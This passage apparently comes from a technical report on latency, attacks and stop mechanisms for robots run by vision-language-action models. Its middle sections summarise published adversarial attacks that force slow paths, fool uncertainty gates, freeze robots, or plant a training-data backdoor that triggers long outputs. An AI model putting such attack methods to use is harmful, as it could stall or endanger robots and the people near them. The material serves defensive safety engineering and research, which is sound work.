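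Sinha and colleagues reduced the variation in timing by keeping the whole cycle on the GPU, from the arrival of an image to the output. The difference between the fastest and slowest calls fell to 0.009–0.086 milliseconds across the five networks they tested. The method requires a fixed sequence of operations, memory set aside in advance, a locked clock speed and a reserved part of the GPU. It does not control competition for the GPU's shared cache and memory bandwidth. They measured how long the network's operations took but did not derive an upper bound, and their networks were much smaller than a VLA.

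Other programs can slow the GPU itself. On small Jetson computers, running time roughly doubled once the number of concurrent networks exceeded half the number of processor cores, according to *Profiling Concurrent Vision Inference Workloads on NVIDIA Jetson* (2025). According to *DARIS* (2025), running one network at a time makes its duration predictable but reduces how much work the GPU can do, while running several together leads to time bounds far longer than most calls need. DARIS uses the longest recent running time instead of such a bound, which suits applications that can tolerate an occasional late result. That figure would not reflect a rare stall until after it had happened.

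This choice affects safety designs that use several networks. *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (2026) describes a proposal, from an international technical report on AI and functional safety, to run several different networks and combine their outputs by voting. Voting reduces reliance on any one network, but networks that share a GPU can slow one another down.

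Skipping inference can make the remaining calls slower, because processors often lower their clock speed when they have little to do. *Is Your AI Fast Enough to Run a Fusion Reactor?* (2026) gives an example of a small network that took 89 microseconds per call when it ran 1,000 times a second, but 228 microseconds when it ran 400 times a second. A controller that skipped inference on an easy stretch of road might therefore be slowest on its first call afterwards. Locking the clock speed prevents this slowdown but uses energy, so skipping saves less.

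### Limits on missed deadlines

If a controller can't meet every deadline, an engineer can limit how closely the misses cluster. An (m, K) rule allows at most m missed deadlines in any K consecutive steps. With m = 2, K = 10 and 50-millisecond steps, no command stays in force for more than 150 milliseconds, because after two consecutive misses the next step must produce a new command on time.

An average miss rate gives no such limit. At 20 steps a second, a 20% miss rate allows 14,400 misses in an hour. If they all happened in a row, the robot would receive no new command for 12 minutes.

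A controller can enforce a limit of two missed deadlines in any ten steps by counting the misses over the last nine. If there have been two, it must use a shorter computation with a known time bound at the next step. This method fails if the cause of the delay also slows the shorter computation, as a stall of the whole computer would. The engineer also has to show that the robot stays safe under every pattern of misses the limit allows, which is easier with plan tracking than with command hold.

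### Measured percentiles and true bounds

Published latencies are usually averages or medians. *TurboVLA* (2026) reports the median of 50 runs after a warm-up, excluding the time for preparing or sending data, so about half the runs took at least that long. A 95th-percentile limit is stricter, but at 20 calls a second it still allows one slower call every second on average. In a timing test, the model selected for the Wisconsin van met its 95th-percentile requirement, but 7 of its 310 plans missed the 1.2-second deadline.

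Even a test without a single miss does not establish a bound. If each call has a probability p of being late, the chance of no misses in n independent calls is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest miss rate that the test leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Even if a test of 3,000 calls has no misses, the true miss rate could still be about 0.1%, which is 72 misses an hour at 20 calls a second. Supporting a claim of at most one miss an hour would take about 216,000 calls without a miss, or three hours of testing. For at most one miss in 1,000 hours, the test would have to run for 125 days without a miss.

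The calculation assumes that calls are independent and that the test conditions match those in use. Both assumptions are often false for delays, and even thousands of test calls on an otherwise idle computer provide little evidence about delays on a busy one. In the fusion study, one network missed 19,935 of 20,000 deadlines when four other programs shared its processor core, and giving it priority over them solved the problem. On the Wisconsin van, ReCogDrive's median inference time rose from 627 milliseconds when it ran alone to 1,334 when the van's usual software was also running, mostly because of programs that displayed data on a screen.

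An engineer can allow for clustering by treating each complete run as one observation and varying the software load, temperature and scenes between runs. Sixty independent runs without a miss would support the claim that fewer than about 5% of such runs contain one.

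## Attacks that make a robot skip, stall or freeze

Delays can also be deliberate. A gate adjusts the amount of computation based on the robot's inputs, so anyone who can change what the camera records may be able to change when the robot checks its camera or how long it computes. With a fixed schedule, a misleading sign could still cause a wrong action, but it could not make the controller pause.

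### Two ways to mislead a gate

*Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) distinguishes two attacks on a model's uncertainty estimate. In both, the attacker changes an image by no more than a set amount. An overconfidence attack minimizes the model's estimated uncertainty for the changed image, and an underconfidence attack maximizes it.

An attack that creates false certainty makes a sleep gate skip inference, so the robot keeps moving on old information. In the earlier example of a car with 400-millisecond sleeps and 250 milliseconds of slack, an attack that raised the share of time asleep from 20% to 80% would quadruple the share of hazards the car reacts to too late. An attacker who could also push an object into the road just as a sleep began would make the car react too late every time.

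An attacker who makes the gate falsely uncertain about every image forces them all through the full network. In the earlier example, where the gate's mean latency was 105 milliseconds, every call would then take 305. If the deadline allows for 305 milliseconds, the attack only wastes energy, but if the designer based the deadline on the mean, every output is late. Wen and colleagues found that 100 milliseconds of latency can nearly halve a VLA's success with moving targets. If the gate sets the execution horizon, the attack would make the robot replan constantly, which caused real arms to hesitate or stall in the AutoHorizon tests.

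### Forcing the slow path

Most of the evidence concerns attacks that make a network falsely uncertain, and the early work used image classifiers. *A Panda?* (Hong, Kaya and colleagues, 2020) introduced DeepSloth, an attack on early-exit networks. Its efficacy score is close to 1 if most images exit the network very early and 0 if none do. On one network, small changes to recorded images cut efficacy from 0.77 to 0.01 and accuracy from 88% to 13%. Another version of the attack cut efficacy to 0.02 but kept accuracy at 81%, so checking the network's answers would reveal little.

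For these results, the attacker knew every detail of the network and altered each image separately. When Hong and colleagues prepared the changes on a different type of network, efficacy fell only to 0.63. When they applied a single change to all images, efficacy fell to 0.62. A sticker on a camera lens would also have to work on every frame, because the attacker could not adapt it to each one.

A gate can also send uncertain images from a small model on the robot to a larger one on a server. *GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) attacked such a gate using recorded images of everyday objects and raised the share of images sent to the server from 46.3% to 99.9%. With a gate based on entropy, the measure ETD-MAPPO uses, the share rose from 44.7% to 100%. These attacks required full knowledge of the small model and the gate. An attacker who could observe only whether each image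 went to the server still reached 88.5%, with at most 31 observations per image.

If several robots share the server, altered images from some of them can delay the others. Gu and colleagues simulated the queue at such a server using measured running times, with half of all requests coming from the attacker. The 99th-percentile delay for other users rose from 166 to 1,737 milliseconds, although the attacker sent no extra requests. The server was already close to capacity. The increase ranged from 2.3 to 12.8 times, depending on how requests were spaced.

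### Slowing a vehicle's perception and reasoning

Some driving software takes longer on crowded scenes even without a gate. A tracker compares each newly detected object with each object it is already following, so false objects quickly multiply its work. *SlowTrack* (2023) creates false objects by altering camera images, and *SlowPerception* (2024) does so by projecting patterns. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys these attacks and two others, DetStorm and CP-FREEZER.

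| Attack | How it reaches the car | Reported delay | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlowTrack | Altered camera images | Perception takes 28.4 times as long on average | Simulated car crashes in about 95% of runs |
| SlowPerception | Projected patterns | 2.5 s on average | Simulated car collides in 97% of runs |
| DetStorm | Projected patterns | Up to 8.1 s | Timed on the target hardware |
| CP-FREEZER | Messages between vehicles | More than 3 s per frame | Real vehicle testbed |

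A car moving at 50 kilometres an hour travels 35 metres in 2.5 seconds. The attacks may be hard to carry out on a public road. An attacker using SlowTrack needs to know about the target's models, and its designers say it is unclear whether it would work in the physical world.

The survey also describes EVADE, an independent re-evaluation of four attacks that flood object detectors with false objects. The attacks did not carry over to other versions or sizes of the same detector, and each of three defences removed their effect on the number of reported objects. The EVADE researchers calculated that the attacks could not make a detector exceed a limit of 100 to 500 milliseconds if the GPU did the filtering. They did not test SlowTrack, which overloads the tracker.

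Text in a scene can also slow models that reason in words. Han, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, added readable text to 3,000 recorded road scenes, which made three vision-language models take up to 6.96 times as long to give a driving decision. Printed text in front of a camera caused delays of up to 4.74 times. The attacker needed only to query the models and time their answers, without access to their internals. The study measured the delay before a decision, not its effect on a moving vehicle.

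Few attacks have slowed the models that choose a robot's actions. Gu and colleagues reviewed attacks on these models and identified only one with a measured increase in computation. In that attack, the attacker adds examples to a driving model's training data so that a certain reflection in the camera image later makes the model give abnormally long answers.

### Making a gate falsely certain

Hong and colleagues also observed the opposite effect when, before developing DeepSloth, they tried existing attacks that aim only to cause wrong answers. One of these made a network confident in its wrong answers, so it stopped early. Its efficacy rose from 0.52 to 0.82 while its accuracy fell from 87% to 1%.

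No published attack appears to target a sleep gate in a physical robot. Evidence from early-exit networks and GateDrain suggests that such an attack would work. This inference is strongest for entropy gates, which apply the same formula to a network's output probabilities in both settings.

Sleep could make an attack easier because the attacker has to mislead the gate on fewer frames. If a robot runs at 50 Hz and sleeps for 0.4 seconds at a time, that is only one frame in 20. However, the camera's view changes as the robot moves, and an alteration that works from one angle may fail from another. A gate that compares 20 sampled plans may also be harder to mislead, because the altered image would have to make all the plans agree.

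Attacks through a camera can affect physical robots. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026), researchers placed a printed patch, 18 centimetres square, in the workspace of an arm controlled by OpenVLA, and the arm mishandled objects and failed its tasks. The patch targeted the arm's actions, not a gate that decides when to skip computation.

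### Freezing the robot

An attacker can also make the model output no movement while it runs normally. *FreezeVLA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) altered camera images to make a VLA end its action sequence or do nothing. The attack succeeded 95.4% of the time on OpenVLA, 73.3% on SpatialVLA and 59.8% on π0, averaging 76.2%. It changed each pixel value by at most 1.6% of its range. Random noise of the same size froze OpenVLA 8.3% of the time and never froze the other two.

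The attacker did not know the user's instruction, and the same altered image could freeze a model under many instructions. An operator who noticed the problem and gave a new command might therefore get no response. The attacker needed full knowledge of the model and direct control over its input image. The tests used images from simulated tasks and no physical robot.

A freeze can last because the robot's view stays the same, so the altered image keeps working. It can also look like standby or a finished task. An arm that freezes at rest may only delay work, but a vehicle that freezes in a traffic lane may cause a collision. An entropy gate could make a freeze worse, because an attack that makes "do nothing" highly probable also lowers the entropy, which may let the controller sleep. This is also an inference, since the FreezeVLA tests did not include a gate.

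Other attacks stop a robot without altering its camera image. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (2026) describes how short safety warnings can make a robot halt when its microphone picks them up. The attacker only has to get the words into the audio. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes TrojanRobot, an attack demonstrated in the physical world. One version makes the robot stop progressing, but the attacker has to get a tampered vision model into the robot's software.

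### Caps that work without detecting an attack

A hard cap on both sleep and computation limits the harm from false certainty and false uncertainty. Suppose a car's software ends every sleep after 0.2 seconds and every computation after 0.3, and the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond. As in the earlier worst case, where a hazard appears just after a camera frame, the longest reaction time is

0.3 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1 second

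The cap prevents an attacker from lengthening the sleep by making the gate falsely certain, or the computation by making it falsely uncertain. The attacker can still make the one-second delay common. Even if nobody notices the attack, the car keeps its safety margin as long as its speed and following distance allow for a one-second delay, not just the average delay. The cap cannot ensure that the network recognises the hazard in the new frame, especially if the attacker has altered that frame too.

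Gu and colleagues point out that a cap on computation has no attack detector to evade, but can harm normal operation. The cap also has to take effect before the computationally heavy step begins. In EVADE, limiting an object detector to 10 reported objects reduced the number of false objects passed to the tracker, but not the detector's own computation.

TrackShield, a defence against SlowTrack, caps how many objects enter the tracker's comparisons. On a small onboard computer, this cut tracking time under attack from 139.9 to 12.6 milliseconds. With two further measures, the share of 50-millisecond deadlines missed fell from 100% to 0.7%. Tracking accuracy did not recover, so the car could still lose track of a real pedestrian. In another test, a step before the cap took 10.85 of the tracker's 10.94 seconds. A designer therefore also needs a time limit that covers everything from the camera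 image to the command.

A cap can also protect a shared server. In the GateDrain tests, Gu and colleagues limited how many images the server would accept and used the small model's answer for the rest. The 99th-percentile delay fell from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds. But the server refused 52.1% of legitimate requests from users who had not proved their identity, compared with about 1.3% of legitimate requests from users who had. A fleet operator could avoid most refusals by registering each robot.

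### Random wake-ups and a second sensor

A controller can also wake at random moments, whatever the gate's output. This defence appears to have no published test, but the extra computation it requires can be calculated. Suppose a 50 Hz controller sleeps for up to 20 steps and has a 10% chance of waking at each earlier step. The average sleep falls to 8.8 steps, so the network runs more than twice as often, but 13.5% of sleeps still last the full 0.4 seconds. A fixed sleep of nine steps would run the network about as often and never exceed 0.18 seconds.

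Random wake-ups are more useful against an attacker who can make a hazard appear just as a sleep starts. If the hazard leaves 0.1 seconds of slack, a fixed sleep of 0.18 seconds always makes the response late, while random wake-ups make it late 59% of the time. Neither helps much if a misleading sign stays in view and the network processes it again on waking. Random wake-ups should therefore supplement a cap rather than replace it.

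A second sensor, such as a radar or a contact sensor, can wake the controller when the camera image is misleading, but it adds hardware, uses power and can cause false alarms. The second signal should not come from another network processing the same image, because an attack on one network can also affect the other. In GateDrain, image changes designed for the small model also lowered the server model's accuracy on those images from 90.6% to 82.4%. Other sensors can be attacked too, and the survey describes an attack that slows the processing of laser-scanner data. A simple distance check with a fixed running time would give an attacker less to exploit.

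### Robust training and its costs

In robust training, a network learns from altered images as well as normal ones. Hong and colleagues found that this raised one network's efficacy under DeepSloth from 0.01 to about 0.33. But on unaltered images, accuracy fell from 89% to 72% and efficacy from 0.77 to 0.61. Training on DeepSloth images alone preserved more of the savings, with an efficacy of 0.74 on unaltered images and 0.44 under attack. However, accuracy under one ordinary attack was only 14%, little better than the undefended network's 10%.

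Defences designed to protect uncertainty estimates are also scarce. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) identifies only one earlier work that proposed any. Filtering the image first does not reliably stop attacks. Gu and colleagues tested 12 filter settings, including compression and added noise, and an attacker who accounted for the filter still caused at least 99.8% of images to be sent to the server.

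### Why freezes need a different defence

Caps on sleep and computation do not prevent a freeze, because the model still finishes on time and produces valid output. A timer could raise an alarm if a robot with an unfinished task stops moving, but it would also go off while the robot waits for a person to move away. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) warns that monitors placed late in the control chain may detect an attack only after the robot has become unavailable.

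*Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* reports that any instruction a designer gives the model to suppress its response to false spoken warnings also suppresses its response to real ones.

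## Human interventions that go unanswered, and stops that bypass the model

People working beside a robot that does not respond to spoken warnings need another way to stop it. A person's stop command can reach the motors in three ways. It can enter the model as an observation, such as a new spoken instruction. It can trigger a software interrupt, which cancels the current plan without waiting for the model that made it. Or it can open a hardware circuit that acts on the drives, the electronics that power the motors.

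### Waiting for the model

If a spoken stop goes through the model, the delay between the person's decision to stop the robot and the start of braking is

delay = u + r + s + L + A

Here u is the time to say the command and r is the time to recognise the speech. As before, s is the remaining sleep time, L is the time for one inference and A is the actuation time. For a robot carrying out a chunk of actions, s is the time until the model next takes in new input.

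Park, Jeong and Gong (2026) point out in *Premover* that saying "stop" takes less than half a second, but entering a full instruction can take several seconds. They let a robot start work on a partial instruction, which cut average task time from 60.5 to 49.7 seconds. A robot could halt on the first word of a sentence in the same way. However, a robot that starts early may already be moving its arm when the speaker adds "but not yet".

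A controller that never skips inference still has some delay. In *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025), the VLA π0.5 took 76 to 97 milliseconds per inference, and the local network added 10 to 20 milliseconds. With the slower version, the robot carried out about six more actions of 20 milliseconds each before a new plan was ready.

The model also has to respond correctly to the command. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *VITA-E*, found that a vision-language model's accuracy on emergency stops rose from 0% to 100% after they trained it to control a robot. They created the training examples by inserting "Stop!" at random points in recordings of robots at work. Many VLAs learn only from demonstrations that run from start to finish, with one instruction at the beginning, so they may never have encountered a command to stop halfway.

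*HODAgent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a physical robot that took another step after a person told it to stop. A Unitree G1 humanoid was walking toward the person to wave at them when they said "Stop approaching me!" One model interpreted speech while another planned the robot's movements. The speech model was still processing the request 1.46 seconds later, when the planner started another step of 0.3 metres. The stop took effect after that step, so the robot took longer than 1.46 seconds to stand still.

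The G1's control software could cancel a movement in progress, but the spoken command had to pass through the speech model first. A fast interrupt is therefore of little use if the software that triggers it is slow.

### Interrupting the plan

An interrupt removes the sleep and the main model's inference from the delay:

delay = u + r + c + A

where c is the time until the software next checks for the signal. At 50 Hz, c is at most 20 milliseconds. The speech recogniser has to keep running while the main model sleeps, which uses some of the energy that sleeping saves.

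VITA-E runs two copies of its model. One controls the robot while the other listens, and if the listening copy recognises a stop command, it ends the first copy's control loop and sends a halt command to the robot. This worked in all 30 trials on a humanoid, though the true failure rate could still be as high as 9.5% (at 95% confidence). Liu and colleagues did not report how long the robot took to stop. VITA-E's spoken replies took 2.26 seconds on average, but the stop signal is the first thing the model outputs, so a halt is probably quicker. The second copy adds to the computation that inference skipping is meant to reduce.

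A smaller speech component could do this job. *Voice Agents* (2026), a survey, describes DuplexSLA, a speech model that can label an interruption on a 160-millisecond clock while the model is still talking. It also describes MIRA, which controls the speech and gestures of an Astribot S1 robot and handles interruptions on a fast path, separate from its slower decisions about whose turn it is to speak. Both deal mainly with conversation, where missing an interruption is rude but not dangerous.

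An interrupt can also respond to a person who has not given a command. *Tripwire* (Chen, Zong and colleagues, 2026) describes TRIP, a system in which a large supervising model directs a VLA. Each time the supervisor starts the VLA, it writes a short program that checks the camera images while the arm moves. If a hand comes too close, the program halts the arm, even in the middle of a chunk, before the supervisor starts deciding what to do next. On a real arm, a check took 0.24 seconds on average and a supervisor decision took 4.3 seconds.

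In 20 trials, a person blocked the arm's path as it hung up a mug or a towel. The arm completed 13 of them without touching the person. It completed none when the VLA worked alone or when the supervisor could step in only between calls. TRIP also halts the arm if a check takes longer than 4 seconds, but the arm can keep moving until then.

Few papers report measured response times to human commands. HODAgent gives a time for one episode, VITA-E gives a success rate but no time, and TRIP gives the time for a camera check. *PhysiOmniDuplex-Bench* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares five commercial speech-and-vision services on 1,507 interaction sessions, but its tests of how quickly a robot's actions can be interrupted are still only planned. A useful test would give a stop command just after a long sleep begins and measure the time until the robot is standing still.

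### Acting on the drives

For an emergency stop button, the delay is

delay = m + e + A

where m is the time to reach and press the button and e is the time the circuit takes to respond, usually a few hundredths of a second.

*Safety of machinery — Emergency stop function* (ISO 13850, 2015) sets the main rules. A single human action must be enough to trigger the stop. The function must be "available and operational at all times" and override all other functions in every operating mode, without impairing protective functions such as the release of trapped people. The stop stays in force until someone deliberately resets it, and the reset must not restart the machine. The override rule predates learned controllers and already appeared in ISO (1996).

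A stop that works only when an idle network next runs is not available at all times, so a spoken command can be a useful addition to an emergency stop but cannot replace it.

IEC 60204-1, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for the electrical equipment of machines, divides stops into three categories. Another IEC standard, IEC 61800-5-2, defines matching functions inside the drives.

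| Category | What happens | Drive function | Allowed as an emergency stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the motors ends at once | Safe torque off | Yes |
| 1 | The drives brake the machine, then power ends | Safe stop 1 | Yes |
| 2 | The drives brake the machine and power stays on | Safe stop 2 | No |

Safe torque off prevents a drive from supplying the energy a motor needs to produce torque. It works even if the robot's main computer has crashed or is asleep. But it does not brake the motor, so a moving machine coasts and a raised arm can fall unless a mechanical brake holds it.

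ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, covers the robot in one part and its installation in another. The 2025 edition sets out the safety functions that robots need and how reliable each must be. These include the emergency stop and the protective stop, which a safety device such as a light curtain can trigger automatically. A protective stop can leave the motors powered if a safety function checks that the robot stays still.

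A stop that bypasses the model can catch failures that the policy does not detect. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* reports tests on a robot arm that averaged overlapping plans. With 100 or 200 milliseconds of added delay, the arm swung so violently that its protective stop triggered.

These circuits differ from a spoken stop even more in reliability than in speed. ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related control systems, rates them by performance level. At level d, common for robot safety functions, the average probability of a dangerous failure is below one in a million per hour. Thirty successful trials are far too few to demonstrate a failure rate even close to that.

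### A spoken stop against a button

Suppose a wheeled robot is moving at 1 metre per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, so it needs 0.25 metres to stop once braking begins. Saying "stop" takes 0.4 seconds and recognising it takes 0.3. Inference takes 0.1 seconds, the robot reads new input every 0.5 seconds, and the drives take 0.05 seconds to respond. The robot checks the interrupt every 0.02 seconds. Pressing a button within reach takes 0.5 seconds, and the circuit takes another 0.02.

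| Path | Longest delay before braking | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken, through the model | 1.35 s | 1.60 m |
| Spoken, through an interrupt | 0.77 s | 1.02 m |
| Button within reach | 0.57 s | 0.82 m |
| Button 2 metres away | 1.82 s | 2.07 m |

If the model takes in new input just as the word ends, its delay falls to 0.85 seconds, close to that of the interrupt. If it can sleep for a full second, the longest delay rises to 1.85 seconds. The interrupt's delay does not depend on the sleep, but it does depend on the speech recogniser. If recognition took 2 seconds instead of 0.3, the robot would travel 2.72 metres.

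The distant button is slower than either spoken stop because the person has to walk to it at 1.6 metres per second. A portable button avoids the walk, and ISO 13850 covers portable stations, with or without a cable. A button also works in a noisy workshop, where a speech recogniser may miss the word. Providing both a button and a spoken stop makes sense, since someone whose hands are full can still shout.

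All these delays start when the person decides to stop the robot, but noticing the problem can take much longer. In *Mirror Eyes* (2025), 33 people watched a robot make mistakes and told it to stop. In one test, they took an average of 5.52 seconds with ordinary screen-based eyes and 4.66 seconds when the eyes also displayed a reflection of what the robot was attending to. The slowest person took 12.73 seconds. These times include more than human reaction, because the clock started when the software began the wrong action, which could be before the robot visibly moved. Still, they explain why ISO treats the emergency stop as an extra measure that must not replace guards and automatic safety functions.

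### Corrections, pushes and takeovers

Many interventions are less drastic than a stop, such as saying "the other cup", pushing a robot's arm aside or taking hold of a steering wheel.

A spoken correction has to go through a model, because no circuit can interpret a phrase like "the other cup". In two small sets of tests, corrections also failed more often than stops. In the HODAgent tests, Chen and colleagues found that the humanoid halted and recovered a stable stance in 9 of 10 trials, but handled a correction while moving in only 6 of 10. VITA-E switched tasks in 28 of 30 trials and made an emergency stop in 30 of 30. In the two failed trials, the model treated the new command as conversation and answered aloud while the robot continued its old task.

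A designer can make corrections safer by having an interrupt pause the robot while the model interprets the words. It can be hard to tell whether the words are meant for the robot. In one scene used by Feng and colleagues, a shopper asks a robot for directions while two other people talk to each other beside her. The pause should be easy to trigger, because ignoring a real "stop" can injure someone, while pausing for someone else's conversation wastes only a few seconds.

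When VITA-E switches tasks after the pause, the arm first returns to its starting position by reversing its recorded movements. If a person has just reached into the space the arm left, the arm could hit them on its way back. Checking the camera again before the arm retreats would reduce that risk.

If a person pushes the arm while the policy is skipping inference, the push may have no effect on the policy, and the servo resists it. When the person lets go, the arm returns to its old path because the rest of the action chunk still contains the old targets. Many arms designed to work near people measure the force at their joints and can stop or give way without the policy. ISO 10218 covers hand guiding, in which a person moves the robot directly. Once the person lets go, the controller should discard the old chunk and take a new observation before the arm moves.

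In a car, a conventional steering column lets the driver turn the wheels whether or not the model is running, although the driver may have to overcome the steering motor. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires the driver's steering to override the system once it exceeds a threshold that filters out accidental touches. In a car without a mechanical link between the steering wheel and the road wheels, the override depends on electronics, which must keep working when the driving model is not running. When the driver's grip loosens, the car must not resume a plan made before the takeover. Requiring a deliberate action to restart automated driving prevents this, much as a manual reset prevents a machine from restarting after an emergency stop.

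### When cutting power adds danger

Cutting power is the simplest way to stop a machine, but it can increase the stopping distance. If the wheeled robot in the example coasts to a halt at 0.5 metres per second squared, it needs 1 metre to stop instead of 0.25. For a person with a stop button within reach, this raises the total distance from 0.82 to 1.57 metres, almost as far as with a spoken stop that goes through the model. A brake that engages when power is lost avoids this.

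A robot arm can fall or drop its load when a stop cuts its power. If a joint's brake takes 0.1 seconds to engage, a freely falling load drops 5 centimetres in that time. A gripper that needs power to stay closed releases whatever it is holding. ISO therefore notes that brakes and devices such as magnetic chucks, which hold metal parts in place, may have to keep operating during an emergency stop.

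A humanoid needs its motors to stay upright, even when standing still, so its balance controller must keep running when the planner stops. In the HODAgent tests, a halt counted as a success only if the robot regained a stable stance. If a 35-kilogram robot loses power and its centre of mass falls by 0.6 metres, the fall releases about 200 joules, as much as a 10-kilogram weight dropped from 2 metres. A category 1 stop could let the robot crouch or sit before the power goes off, but this may be impossible if the balance controller itself has failed.

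A car that loses drive power in a fast lane becomes an obstacle for the cars behind it. Under UN Regulation No. 157, a lane-keeping system that reaches the limit of what it can handle prompts the driver to take over. It normally waits at least 10 seconds before it starts a minimum-risk manoeuvre, which slows the car in a controlled way. The car must still be able to brake during that time, because 10 seconds is far too long to wait when a pedestrian is in the road.

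Many robots therefore need options between full power and no power. *Runtime Safety Engineering* (2026) analyses the hazards of a mobile robot whose local safety logic could only let it run normally or trigger an emergency stop. It could not slow the robot down when perception became unreliable, and the human operator received only periodic logs. The analysis lists a missing or late stop command as a hazard when a person is within braking distance.

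A graduated response can be less effective at avoiding contact than a fixed stop. In simulated kitchens, Chen and colleagues compared TRIP with a fixed rule that held the robot still whenever a person was within 0.6 metres. The fixed rule avoided contact in 86.0% of episodes and TRIP in 81.3%. However, the robot completed its task without contact in only 16.1% of episodes under the fixed rule, compared with 38.7% under TRIP. That lower task success may be acceptable if the fixed rule is a last line of defence, but operators would be tempted to switch the rule off if it were the robot's only way of responding to people.

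### Approved exits when permission ends

An operator may also withdraw permission for a task when nothing has gone wrong, for example because a shift has ended or the wrong order is being prepared. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, distinguishes this from a fault or a hazard, since a safe action can still be unauthorised. Stopping halfway can be dangerous, so Gill-Lakhowal recommends that engineers define approved exit states in advance.

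The right way to stop depends on what the robot is doing. An empty arm can stop where it is. An arm pouring hot liquid should first tilt the container back, and an arm holding a heavy part over a bench should set it down. Some factories already have suitable definitions for these different stops. PackML, a standard set of operating states for packaging machines, distinguishes holding, stopping and aborting, and ISA-88 has a similar structure for batch production. Engineers still need to check that these definitions cover every action a learned policy can take.

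A controller that sleeps should have its exit ready before each sleep. If permission ends during the sleep, the low-level software can carry out the exit without first running the large model. A stored exit can become unsafe if the scene changes, so it should be short and slow, and a safety sensor should be able to stop it. An emergency stop must take priority over the exit.

Gill-Lakhowal recommends testing the exits by withdrawing permission at random points and comparing the robot's behaviour with the approved plan. Engineers should also record how long each withdrawal takes to reach the motors. They should also test withdrawals just after a sleep starts and at transitions between actions, such as when an object is in the gripper but still touching the table.

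### Time limits in standards and law

ISO 13850 requires a machine to stop "in an appropriate manner" without creating additional hazards, but sets no maximum stopping time. It suggests choosing the deceleration rate and stop category to suit the machine. IEC 60204-1 defines the stop categories and also sets no general time limit. ISO 10218 requires robot makers to supply stopping times and distances, which the company installing the robot uses in its risk assessment. ISO 13855 limits stopping time only indirectly, through the distance it requires between a safeguard and the hazard.

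Standards for particular machines can be stricter than general ones, and they take precedence where the two differ. ISO 19085-1, for woodworking machines, normally requires braked tools to stop turning within 10 seconds. No equally general figure applies to robots, because a stopping time that is safe for a slow arm behind a fence could be far too long for a humanoid in a kitchen.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive, applies from 20 January 2027. It requires most machines to have an emergency stop that ends the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating further risks. Machines whose behaviour changes through learning must be correctable at all times to keep them safe. If an autonomous mobile machine needs a supervisor, that person must be able to stop it remotely or bring it to a safe state. Ordinary road vehicles fall under separate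 rules.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The people overseeing a system must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it "to a halt in a safe state". The National Law Review reported in July 2026 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*) that an amendment had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law. Whether Article 14 applies to a particular robot depends on how the Act and the relevant product law classify its AI.

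Neither law sets a response time in seconds, so a manufacturer has to justify one for each machine. It would be hard to argue that a robot stops as quickly as possible if its stop button only adds a word to the next input of an idle model.

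## Monitors and backup controllers that stay awake

A stop button works only if a person notices the problem in time. Engineers can automate part of that monitoring with a component that runs continuously and needs less computation than the main model, which allows the main model to pause. This component may be a timer, a counter, a sensor or a complete second controller.

### Watchdogs and skip caps

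A watchdog is a timer that restarts whenever a fresh command arrives. If it runs out, it triggers a fixed response, such as braking. It needs no camera and very little power.

The timer has to run outside the software it checks. *Big Brains, Tiny Board* (Sadler, Graham and Worley, 2026) describes a camera instrument that photographs fruit flies in an incubator while an AI agent maintains its software. During development, stopping a video service for unrelated work also stopped the recording, and 51 hours passed before anyone noticed. The team then added a separate service that receives regular check-ins and messages a researcher's phone when they stop. A robot needs a response within milliseconds, but its timer must be separate for the same reason, because a crashed program cannot report its own crash.

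Inference skipping complicates the use of a watchdog timer, because a sleeping controller sends no commands even when nothing is wrong. If a car's software allows 0.2 seconds of sleep and 0.3 seconds of computation, a simple timer must wait at least 0.5 seconds. In that time, a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 7 metres. The controller can shorten this wait by including in each command the time when the next one is due. A stuck program may also keep resending an old command, so the timer should restart only for a command based on a newer image.

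A skip cap forces a full run of the model after a set number of skips, whatever the gate's output. At 50 Hz, a cap of 10 skips limits continuous skipping to 0.2 seconds. If the control loop slows to 25 Hz, the same cap allows 0.4 seconds, so the cap should also limit elapsed time. The counter should restart only after the model has processed a new image, because the ElegantVLA settings that reuse an old summary of the scene could otherwise reset it. Engineers can choose the cap by judgement or calculate it from how the machine moves.

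### Sensors that wake the model

The robot needs event-triggered control to respond to hazards while the model sleeps, since neither a watchdog nor a cap does this. A sensor that stays on, such as a radar, laser scanner or joint force sensor, wakes the model when its reading crosses a threshold.

If h is the time the sensor needs to detect the hazard and k the time the model needs to wake, the reaction time becomes

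reaction time = min(s, h + k) + L + A

where s, L and A are again the remaining sleep, the inference time and the actuation time. The sensor can shorten only the first term. Once awake, the model still has to run.

### The Simplex architecture

A second controller can act without waiting for the model. In run-time assurance, a simple, checked component overrides a complex controller when a safety condition is about to fail. The best-known form, the Simplex architecture, was originally meant to let factories replace control software while the plant was running, without a bug in the new version causing damage (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995, *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*).

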